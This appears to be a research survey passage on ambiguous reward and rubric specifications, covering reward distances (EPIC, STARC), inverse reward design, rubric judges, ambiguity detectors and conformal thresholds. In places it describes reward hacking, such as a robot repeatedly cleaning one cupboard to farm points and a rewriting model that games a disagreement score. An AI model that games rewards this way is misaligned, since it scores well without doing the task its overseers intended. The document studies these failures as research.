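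A reward written in code at least has one fixed interpretation, which someone can find by inspecting the code. A preference labeller or a judge may interpret the same sentence differently from one case to the next, and nobody can see which interpretation they used without asking for an explanation.

### Why comparing the code is not enough

Having a model write several reward functions from the same sentence and comparing their code can reveal an ambiguous reward definition, but it can also flag differences that don't affect behaviour. For example, two functions may differ only in the small rewards that engineers often add to make learning faster, because a robot that gets a point only when a room is finished receives little feedback along the way.

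Potential-based shaping adds such feedback without changing which policies are best. The engineer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much a later point is worth compared with a point now. For the hotel robot, take γ = 1 and let Φ be the share of the current room that is clean, with Φ = 0 between rooms and at the end of the shift. Cleaning half the room earns 0.5. Finishing it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the room is still worth one point. If the robot abandons the room halfway, it loses the 0.5 it earned. The total for any shift is the same as before, so the best policy is too.

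A line-by-line comparison would therefore overstate the difference between the plain and shaped versions of reading A, and understate the difference between readings A and B, where only one variable changes.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance that ignores shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

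C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, X′) − R(s, U, X′) − γR(X, U, X′)]

X and X′ are randomly chosen states, U is a randomly chosen action, and E is the average over these choices. The extra terms cancel any potential. For example, raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for leaving s, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by a random action, which the formula subtracts. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves:

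distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the functions are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues used EPIC to compare four rewards in a grid of nine squares. Two of them looked different but were equivalent, and their EPIC distance was 0. The other two had a distance of 0.27, although they had the same best policy when every move worked as intended. When the robot could slip, the best policy for one of them was to take a safer route with a penalty of 1 to avoid a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. A test without slipping would have missed this difference.

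### How distance relates to loss

A small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much the best policy for one can lose under the other, provided that the sample of moves covers what the best policies for both rewards do. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this limit depends on the size of the reward numbers rather than on the gap between the best and worst policies, so even a small distance can allow a loss of much of that gap.

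Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

The function c removes shaping and any other differences that don't affect how the reward ranks policies in a particular environment. Dividing by n removes differences in scale, and m measures the distance between the results. A STARC distance is zero only if the two rewards rank every policy in the same order. It also sets upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

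Gleave and colleagues argued that no reward distance can set a lower limit, in every environment, on the loss from choosing the wrong reward. In a world where actions have no effect, for instance, every policy scores the same, so choosing the wrong reward causes no loss. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for one environment at a time. This matters for ambiguous descriptions because the loss from misreading the hotel's sentence depends on the battery.

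Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. The distance is harder to measure in a continuous environment. On a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped version, where the correct answer is 0, and 1.71 between the reward and its exact opposite. The estimates were in the right order, but the 0.90 alone did not show that the reward and its shaped version were equivalent.

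Researchers can also train a policy on each reward and compare the results, much as ClarifyGPT compares what programs do. The table for P and Q is one such comparison. It gives the loss in points, which a project manager can understand more easily than a distance of 0.27. Gleave and colleagues note that training takes a lot of compute and may fail even when the reward is right, and that the comparison covers only the environment used. Suppose a user wants a delivery robot to prefer dock 1, then dock 2, then dock 3, but the reward ranks them 1, 3, 2. The robot will appear to work correctly until dock 1 is closed, when it will deliver to dock 3 instead of dock 2.

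### Readings that part under optimisation

If the hotel tests its robot only in ten-minute trials, readings A and B always give the same score, because every room the robot finishes takes less than ten minutes and is done within the first ten minutes. The correlation between the two scores is therefore 1, and a distance calculated from total scores is 0. For policies P and Q over a full shift, the correlation is −1 and the same distance is 1.

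Longer tests would not be enough either, because training changes what the robot does. "Every room cleaned" could mean each different room or each time the robot cleans a room. Human cleaners seldom clean a room twice in a shift, so records of their work would score nearly the same under both readings. A robot rewarded for each cleaning could find a cupboard that takes one minute to clean and clean it 80 times in 80 minutes. It would earn 80 points if every cleaning counts, but only 1 if each room counts once. Optimisation searches for high scores, so it tends to find the cases where one reading gives a higher score than the other.

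Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how this can make a reward distance misleading. The task is to guide a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward on three samples of behaviour, then trained policies on it. The table also includes a reward function learned from preferences between runs.

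| Training reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture of both | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random moves, Mirage looked four times closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, and on the expert's moves it looked perfect. But a policy trained on Mirage did far worse than one trained on the learned reward. Testing on a mixture of expert and random moves revealed the problem because the mixture included both moves that got around the wall and moves that strayed from the goal.

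The same applies to a test for ambiguous rewards. The sample should include runs by policies trained on each reading, because those runs are the most likely to separate the readings. A broad sample helps only so far when the reward itself is a learned model. EPIC can require such a model to score moves unlike any in its training data, and those scores may be inaccurate (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022).

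### Writing the code or labelling preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, compare two of the routes using the same descriptions. In the direct method, Gemini 3 reads a description and writes a reward function. Their own method, EARS, works in two stages:

1. **Choose features.** One copy of the model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable quantities, such as the share of the population that is critically ill, and write code to calculate each one.
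2. **Weigh them.** A program makes up pairs of runs by choosing values for these quantities. Gemini 3 reads the description and picks the better run in each pair, by majority vote over three queries. The program then finds weights that fit the choices.

The program takes a batch of candidate pairs and picks the one on which the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers disagree most. It would therefore tend to pick pairs like P and Q, which force a choice between readings.

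The test used three simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Each had two known reward functions as targets. A language model turned each target into a "realistic" description, of the kind a careful person might write, and a more detailed "privileged" one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then measured how similarly the target and the new reward ranked 500 runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for three of the six targets:

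| Target | Description | Direct code | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: minimise health risks | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| | Privileged | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: minimise cost and risk of death | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| | Privileged | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: maximise average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Privileged | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Both methods did well on traffic speed, where the target is a single quantity and there is nothing to trade off. The largest difference was on health risks, where the direct method scored 0.16 with no description of the reward, so neither description clearly helped it. With the realistic description, EARS did worse than the direct method on the other traffic target, which also includes safe distances between cars.

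The direct method's 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29 over three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. The same model, given the same description, produced reward functions of very different quality. This could be because the description was ambiguous or because the model was bad at writing this kind of reward, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The majority vote in EARS also discards useful information, because a two-to-one split is a sign that the description may not settle the comparison.

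Much of the difficulty seems to come from vagueness about how much each goal matters. One pandemic description includes the instruction to be "very hesitant to increase restrictions if the infection rate is currently low". The target formula deducts 10 points for tightening restrictions by one level when nobody is infected, the same as for having the entire population critically ill for one time step. Few readers would guess from "very hesitant" that the two penalties are equal.

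The paper's summary of the other pandemic target also disagrees with its formula. The summary describes a reward that encourages strict restrictions even when infection rates are low. The formula in the appendix subtracts points for strict restrictions at every infection rate, so an engineer who worked from the summary would write a different reward function.

These results don't show how the rewards would perform in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their 500 runs from policies trained on the target reward. They didn't train any policies on the new rewards, because training in these simulators takes so many resources. A reward with a flaw like Mirage's could therefore have scored well.

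### Ambiguous criteria in rubrics

A rubric judge that switches between readings gives them unequal influence. Suppose a judge decides room by room whether the hotel robot has earned a point, and uses reading A with probability p. Policy P earns 3 points either way. Policy Q earns 1 point for its first room and an average of p for each of the other nine, so its expected score is 1 + 9p. Q outscores P when p is more than 2/9, or about 22%. A judge that used reading B three times out of four would still train the robot to follow A, because more points are available under A.

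*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how its team tries to remove such ambiguities before training. (The team works at Surge AI, a data company with a commercial interest in expert-written rubrics.) The person who writes a criterion grades a sample response by hand and checks whether the judge model agrees. If it doesn't, the writer looks for an ambiguity and rewords the criterion. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

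One criterion for a poem was "avoid alliteration", and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The criterion's author had meant the deliberate repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. After the author added this definition, the judge assessed both versions of the poem correctly.

This procedure compares the judge's reading with the author's, which agreement between judges alone can't do. But the test is small, and it revealed the problem only because the sample poem happened to contain "his heart". The new wording may also work better for that judge than for others, which was also a risk with He and colleagues' rewritten rules.

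Sometimes the ambiguity is in the user's request. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that ignored this context would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and a model trained on it would learn to ignore context too. Their rubric writers therefore restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria.

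After training on these rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on unseen tasks than before. This shows that the rubrics are useful for training, but not how much of the gain came from removing ambiguity.

The wording may also leave open how to combine the points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different sets of verdicts can give the same total. If accuracy is worth two points, and politeness and brevity one each, a rude, long, accurate answer ties with a polite, short, wrong one. Their method instead estimates the answer quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts, and it raised the average score on four sets of tasks by 1.7 points. A careless judge can also misapply a clear criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for this by removing the evidence that a criterion requires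 and checking whether the judge still awards the point.

### Using demonstrations to settle a reading

A person who can't describe a task precisely may be able to demonstrate it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines instructions with demonstrations for a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid. A demonstration in which the arm curves around the laptop is also ambiguous, since the user might want it to avoid the laptop or stay close to the person. Together, the instruction and demonstration suggest that the user means "Stay away from the laptop".

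The method has three steps:

1. **Clarify.** GPT-5 receives the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. It suggests one or more complete commands that would explain the difference between the paths.
2. **Mask.** GPT-4o decides which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified command. For the laptop command, these are the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand.
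3. **Train.** A reward model learns to favour the demonstrated paths. It pays a penalty whenever a change in an irrelevant number changes its output.

The ambiguity test covered six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Each came with 10 demonstrations and two kinds of incomplete command, one missing the object ("Stay close") and the other missing the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 42% of the time, since the first kind has three possible objects and the second has two possible relations.

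Clarifying ambiguous commands also raised the masks' F1 score from 0.67 to 0.78, about halfway to the 0.88 for commands that were clear from the start. The improvement came from precision, while recall fell slightly from 0.91 to 0.88.

On new preferences, the full method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than a standard method that received the ambiguous commands. This comparison combines the effects of clarification and masking. It also overstates the benefit of clarification, because Hwang and colleagues ran that step five times and trained on the most accurate set of results, which a user couldn't identify without already knowing the right answers. Their real-robot tests used clear commands, so they provide no evidence about ambiguity.

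A demonstration helps only if the readings call for different behaviour in the situation it shows. If the shortest path already stays far from the laptop, the user has no reason to take a detour, so GPT-5 has none to explain. Similarly, a video of someone cleaning two hotel rooms in ten minutes would fit both A and B.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should treat even a reward function written in code as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. They compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

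Their key assumption is that designers choose reward functions that work well in the environment where they test them. A robot can therefore ask how likely the designer would have been to write this function for each thing they might have wanted:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each possible true reward.

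Suppose the hotel's engineer wrote the code for reading A, and the robot initially considers A and B equally likely to be the intended reading. If the engineer tested the code only in ten-minute trials, both versions would have produced the same behaviour, so the choice of code is no evidence of intent and each reading stays at 50%. If the engineer watched full shifts, the code for A would have produced Q, which is worth 10 points under A and 1 point under B. The code for B would have produced P, which is worth 3 points under either reading. With β = 1, an engineer who wanted A would have written the code for A with probability 99.9%, and one who wanted B would have written it with probability 12%, so the probability of A rises to 89%.

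Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass, and the training map contains no lava. On a new map, a robot that takes the reward literally drives through lava. With the inverse method, the robot has a reason to avoid the lava, because a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. In another test, two sensors always agreed in training but, like two readings of an ambiguous sentence, conflicted in a new situation, where they gave different results for some squares. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

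In both tests, the robot was uncertain about the true reward and planned cautiously, but caution doesn't always lead to a good choice. If each reading of the hotel's sentence is 50% likely, a robot that maximizes its worst-case score would choose P, which is sure to earn 3 points. One that maximizes its average score would choose Q, which would average 5.5. Asking the hotel which reading it meant would be better than either choice.

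The method also needs a list of possible true rewards to start from, so it can't recover a meaning that nobody included. The rubric survey similarly treats each rubric as a single estimate of what good work looks like. It treats reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task well, as overfitting to that estimate.

### Finding the ambiguity before training

Su and colleagues are confident in rewards written from language, but they accept that descriptions can be ambiguous. "Agents should cooperate" could mean that agents should share resources, stay out of each other's way or actively help one another. Different models, or the same model with different prompts, may turn this instruction into quite different reward functions. They list three open research needs: measuring how much rewards change when a description is reworded, reducing ambiguity with structured prompts, and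 detecting when a description omits something the task requires.

They also claim that a description such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" stays valid when the environment changes. The words may stay valid, but a description that worked in one environment needs to be checked again in the next, because the number of practical meanings can change. The hotel's sentence has only one in a ten-minute trial but two in a full shift.

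Another system, CARD, uses a language model instead of a person to judge whether the resulting behaviour matches the description. If the same model wrote the reward, it may misread the description the same way again and approve the wrong behaviour.

None of these studies tests a detector for ambiguous reward definitions, although they contain most of the parts for one. A program could have several models write out the possible readings of a description and turn each reading into a reward function. It could then train a policy for each reward function, score every policy under all of them, and report the largest loss, which would be 70% for the hotel robot. Where training takes too much compute, the program could make up the runs, as EARS does, and ask whoever wrote the description whether cleaning three rooms in ten minutes is better than cleaning ten in eighty.

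## Turning an ambiguity score into a rating

Most detectors produce a number, such as the odds between two parses or the entropy of a panel's answers, but their users want to know whether to rewrite the sentence. A cut-off turns the number into a label, "ambiguous" for sentences above it and "clear" for the rest. The label is easier to act on, but two sentences with the same label can differ greatly, and the same cut-off can mean different things in different documents.

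### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of ambiguous sentences and wrongly flags 20% of clear ones. In 1,000 sentences, the results depend on how many are ambiguous:

| Share of sentences that are ambiguous | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 20% | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 4% |

The general formula, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, is

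precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The detector is equally good in every row, but its flags are usually right in the top row and wrong four times out of five when one sentence in twenty is ambiguous. To reach even 50% precision at that base rate, it would have to flag fewer than 4.7% of clear sentences.

Test sets often contain as many ambiguous sentences as clear ones. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, tested their detector on 20 ambiguous and 20 clear instructions. With Google's Gemma 3, it caught 17 of the ambiguous ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the clear ones, a precision of 81%. With Meta's Llama 3.2, it caught 16 and wrongly flagged 8, a precision of 67%.

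The share of ambiguous instructions is probably different in an operating theatre. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person follows another's instructions. If 11% of a surgeon's instructions were ambiguous, the precision with Gemma 3 would be 34%, and at 4% it would be 15%. The true share may be higher than either figure, because people ask only about the ambiguities they notice.

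The paper's overall surgical results also conflict with its results by type of ambiguity. The results by type add up to 16 correct flags and 3 false alarms for Gemma 3, and 12 correct flags and 4 false alarms for Llama 3.2. These totals match the overall results exactly if "ambiguous" and "clear" are swapped, so one set probably has the groups reversed. If the results by type are right, Llama 3.2 missed eight of the 20 ambiguous instructions, not four.

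Twenty clear instructions are also too few to measure false alarms well. If a detector wrongly flags 4 of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 44%. At a base rate of 5%, precision with Gemma 3 could be between 9% and 44%.

### What balanced test sets leave out

A test set built from known ambiguous sentences contains only ambiguities that somebody noticed or created. It omits the unacknowledged ones, which do the most damage, so recall may be higher on the test than on a real document.

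The clear sentences can be unusual too. AmbiK contains 1,000 pairs of nearly identical instructions for a kitchen robot. In one pair, the clear instruction asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug", and the ambiguous one asks for coffee in "a mug" when the kitchen also has a glass one. This is a hard comparison because the detector has to detect one missing word. But the clear instructions average 26 words and the ambiguous ones 21, so a detector could do better than chance just by counting words. Word count would be useless in a document where nobody had made sentences ambiguous by shortening them.

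Researchers have a practical reason to use balanced sets, since finding 50 ambiguous sentences when only 5% are ambiguous means labeling about 1,000. A compromise that needs less labeling is to measure recall on a balanced set and the false-alarm rate on a random sample of ordinary sentences, then use the formula to estimate precision at several base rates.

### Scores with only a few possible values

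A small panel of judges can produce only a few entropy values. With five yes/no judges, the entropy is 0 bits if they all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if two do. A cut-off can therefore give only two useful rules. Any cut-off between 0 and 0.72 flags every sentence on which the judges aren't unanimous. Any cut-off between 0.72 and 0.97 flags only three-to-two splits, so 0.75 and 0.95 give the same results.

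He and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.9 to choose the most divisive conversations for rewriting rules. Their panel was one model following 12 interpretive strategies, and each strategy gave a yes or a no. The logarithms must be base 2, because with natural logarithms the entropy of a yes/no question can't exceed 0.69. These are the possible scores:

| Dissenters out of 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
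|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |

In a panel of twelve, a minimum score of 0.9 therefore requires at least four dissenters, and so does a minimum of 0.85. In a panel of five, a minimum of 0.9 requires at least two dissenters, which is 40% of the panel instead of a third.

With so few judges, the score depends heavily on chance. Suppose 20% of readers would dissent on a sentence. A random panel of five would be unanimous 33% of the time, split four to one 42% of the time, and split three to two 26% of the time. The same sentence could score 0, 0.72 or 0.97 depending on who was on the panel.

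Averaging scores over many cases hides how disagreement is distributed among them. An average entropy of 0.41 could mean that one strategy in 12 differs from the rest in every conversation, or that the strategies all agree in 59% of conversations and split evenly in the other 41%. An author might ignore a single differing strategy, but should look closely at conversations where the strategies split evenly.

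The cut-off that Zhang and colleagues used, a standard deviation of 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 6, can also give the same label to two different kinds of disagreement. Twelve models reach it if they split evenly between two scores three points apart, but they also reach it (with 1.66) if one model scores 6 and the other eleven score 0. The even split may point to a gap in the specification, while the outlier may just be a badly behaved model. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as a way to find misaligned models.

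They also applied the 1.5 cutoff to smaller groups, where one model can reach it more easily. If the other models all give the same score, one model has to differ from them by six points in a group of twelve, by four in a group of five, and by only three in a pair. Counts of high-disagreement requests are therefore not directly comparable between groups of different sizes.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often sentences are ambiguous, so that 70% of the sentences it scores at 0.7 are ambiguous. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, groups sentences with similar scores, compares each group's average score with the fraction that are ambiguous, and averages the gaps.

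With calibrated scores, a user can choose a cut-off based on the error rate they can tolerate. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a method for estimating the probability that each short stretch of a language model's answer is false. With Qwen3-14B, the method's expected calibration error was 0.013, so its probabilities were off by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The user tests a range of cut-offs on labelled examples and plots the share of text that passes against the error rate within it. A user who can accept errors in 10% of what passes can keep about 80% of the text. An ambiguity detector could work the same way, with a limit on the share of ambiguous sentences that pass without review.

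But calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a balanced test set and gives a sentence a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is ambiguous. In a document where 5% of sentences are ambiguous, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If nothing else has changed, the correct odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%.

A calibrated score also depends on how its labels were defined, including any threshold for how many readers must agree. Wein and colleagues used their 100 English and French sentence pairs to test an older system that detects differences in meaning. Its F1 score was 0.85 under the crowdworkers' loose definition of a difference and 0.75 under the strict one, which counts any mismatch between the meaning graphs.

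### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of always giving one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The usual version has four steps:

1. **Collect.** Gather *n* labelled examples that the model was not trained on.
2. **Score.** For each example, calculate how badly the true label fits the model's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
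3. **Set the threshold.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th score.
4. **Predict.** For a new sentence, keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If only one label remains, "ambiguous" or "clear", the system can give that rating. If both remain, it can report that it is uncertain. With eight examples and α = 0.1, the formula selects the ninth score, but there are only eight, so the method has to keep both labels every time. The method needs at least 9 examples for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

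The guarantee holds for any model, however bad its scores, although a bad model will often be uncertain. But the 90% is an average over all sentences, so an individual rating may be less likely than that to be right. If 5% of sentences are ambiguous, a program that rates every sentence "clear" meets the 90% target, because it is right 95% of the time, but it misses every ambiguous sentence.

Davila and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each label. Their system has a language model score each instruction from 0 to 10 with five different prompts. It then compares the result with 40 labelled examples to check how unusual it would be for an ambiguous instruction and for a clear one. It rejects a label if no more than 10% of the examples with that label, after a small correction, look as unusual as the new instruction. If it rejects both labels or neither, the rating is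 "uncertain", and the robot can ask the surgeon what to do.

At that setting, the system should wrongly reject the true label about 10% of the time, or about twice in each group of 20. Llama 3.2 made eight errors in one group. Either some of these were "uncertain" ratings counted as errors, or the labelled examples weren't representative of the test.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to conversations. A language model scores how ambiguous a question is, and the chatbot keeps asking for clarification until the score falls below a threshold. The method sets this threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the question is clear by the time the chatbot answers. In tests on ClariQ, a dataset of questions and clarifications, a higher probability required more clarifying questions.

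These methods still depend on a useful score. Ivanova and colleagues tested three conformal methods on AmbiK with four models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models), and all three methods performed poorly. They suggest that the probabilities these models gave to possible actions were a poor guide to uncertainty.

### When the model or the text changes

Conformal prediction assumes that the labelled examples and the new sentences are exchangeable, meaning that they differ only by chance. This assumption can fail even if the text and the model stay the same.

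Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only how they ran the models. They used four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision, since companies often compress a model to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer. At temperature T, the model in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

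Temperature can change whether a detector rates a sentence as ambiguous. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model gives one reading of a sentence a probability of 70% and the other 30%. A detector that requires both readings to be above 20% would rate the sentence as ambiguous. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 84% and 16%, so the detector would rate the same sentence as clear.

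Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on four sets of questions with fixed answers, none of them about ambiguity. They ran each model at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, and aimed for 90% coverage, the share of answer sets that contain the right answer:

| Question set | Threshold from the same settings | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
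| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth set, about choosing actions on a phone, average coverage changed by only a few points. The loss of coverage varied so much between models and tasks that Doula and Mühlhäuser found no rule for predicting it. Using the most cautious threshold from all twelve settings restored the target coverage almost everywhere, but made the answer sets larger. An ambiguity detector that did the same would rate more sentences "uncertain".

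Replacing the scoring method is riskier still, because different methods can use different parts of the scale. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested cut-offs for spotting unreliable claims in long answers, and found that a cut-off tuned for one scoring method did substantially worse with another. When only the data set changed, F1 fell by at most 0.028 for scores on individual claims. A team might therefore be able to reuse its cut-off on a similar document, but should choose a new one whenever it changes its detector.

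A larger change in the text can still shift the scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examined four reward models, which rate answers during training, in 23 languages. The less predictable a language's text was to the models, the higher they tended to score it (a correlation of 0.81). A fixed cut-off would therefore be easier to pass in some languages than in others. Scores can differ even within one field. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues mention an early translation program that found several meanings for about 30% of the words in one Russian physics article and 43% in another, so a limit of 35% would pass only the first.

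It is hard to predict how much a change will matter. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by anywhere from under 1% to over 70%. Standard statistical tests detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with how far coverage fell. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes conformal methods that can adjust when the mix of known kinds of text changes. On its language task, though, the standard method also came close to its target on average, with more variation from run to run.

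### Writing to pass the test

A cut-off gives writers a target they can reach without making the text clearer. SBADR discards any parse without a verb phrase, so it would never flag "On-screen weather for the next 24 hours", although this could still mean a forecast or a day-long display. "The product shall show suitable weather information" would probably pass too, because it replaces the ambiguity with vagueness, but a developer couldn't tell from either version what to build.

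A rewriting model can find such loopholes without anyone intending it. The model that turned He and colleagues' rule on long-term risks into a demand for a song or rhyme had been told to preserve the rule's core intent and not to tailor it to particular examples. But it chose revisions by their disagreement score, which didn't account for those instructions.

The same study shows that a low disagreement score doesn't determine what a rule should require. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train six versions of their rewriting model to reduce disagreement. Four rewrote the rule on torture to require condemning torture, and two rewrote it to forbid approving of torture. Either rewrite can score well, as long as the judge gives the same answer under every strategy.

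Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. If readers are evenly divided over a sentence, a panel of five independent judges has a 6% chance of agreeing unanimously. If a writer tries ten rewordings, none of them any clearer, there is a 48% chance that at least one will get a unanimous verdict. If only 20% of readers would dissent, that chance rises to 98%. He et al. reduced this risk by averaging over many conversations and running the final test on new ones, though with the same judge.

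A panel of people or models that took no part in the rewriting would catch some of these false improvements. Comparing readers' verdicts with those the writer recorded beforehand would catch others, such as one in a rule about songs.

### Alternatives and what they cost

A detector can rank sentences instead of labelling them. If a reviewer has time for 50 sentences, the detector shows the 50 with the highest scores. This is still a cut-off, but it keeps the amount of work fixed even if a new model gives every sentence a slightly higher score. However, the reviewer reads 50 sentences whether the document is very clear or very ambiguous, and the ranking alone doesn't show which it is.

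Using more than two labels keeps more of the information in the score but adds boundaries. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues describe LOLITA, a language-processing system that gives each parse a penalty and sorts the penalties into five bands. It labels a parse with a penalty of 99 as having a "minor" problem and one with 101 as having a "major" one, so the user still has to know how close the score was to the boundary.

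Another option is to show the rival readings and let a person decide, as Kiyavitskaya and colleagues proposed. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Wolter and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to customer requests. Its system uses conformal prediction to find a small set of things the customer might want, then asks which one is right. If the model is too uncertain, the system can reject the request as too ambiguous. An author can answer "a forecast, or a display that runs for a day?" in seconds, which makes the question much more useful than a score of 0.93. But the program can show only the readings it has found, and every question takes up someone's time.

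The cut-off can also depend on what mistakes cost. If a false alarm costs one unit of work and a missed ambiguity costs *M* units, it is worth checking a sentence when its probability of being ambiguous is above

1 / (1 + M).

Berry and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests a value for *M* of about 10 if a missed ambiguity surfaces during coding and about 200 if it surfaces after deployment. These are the costs for 1,000 sentences, 50 of them ambiguous, with the detector that has 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate:

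| Policy | False alarms | Missed ambiguities | Cost if M = 10 | Cost if M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 50 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Check flagged sentences | 190 | 5 | 240 | 1,190 |
| Check every sentence | 950 | 0 | 950 | 950 |

If mistakes are found during coding, the detector is worth using despite its 19% precision. If they are found only after deployment, it is better to check every sentence. Only 5 of the 765 unflagged sentences are ambiguous, but the consequences of missing those 5 outweigh the effort of checking all 765. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every ambiguity in the sentences they check. The engineers who built the pump controller would not have, so checking everything may be less worthwhile than the calculation suggests.

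Some ambiguities in a document are also more serious than others. Chantree proposed a tool in which experts rate how serious each ambiguity would be and users set the level they can tolerate. AmbiK similarly distinguishes between types of instruction. A robot should always ask which mug the user prefers, but it shouldn't need to ask whether to use the toaster to make toast. An obvious question is easier to forgive when a wrong guess could be dangerous, such as putting the wrong plate in a microwave. Only 42% of AmbiK's ambiguous instructions concern preferences, so a robot that asked about every ambiguity would ask many questions people would find silly.

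How often a system should ask for clarification also depends on how likely each reading is. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) argues that a system has to estimate these likelihoods for each request to avoid unnecessary questions. When a request has two readings, a question is more useful if readers split evenly between them than if 95% would choose the same one.

### The case for a cut-off

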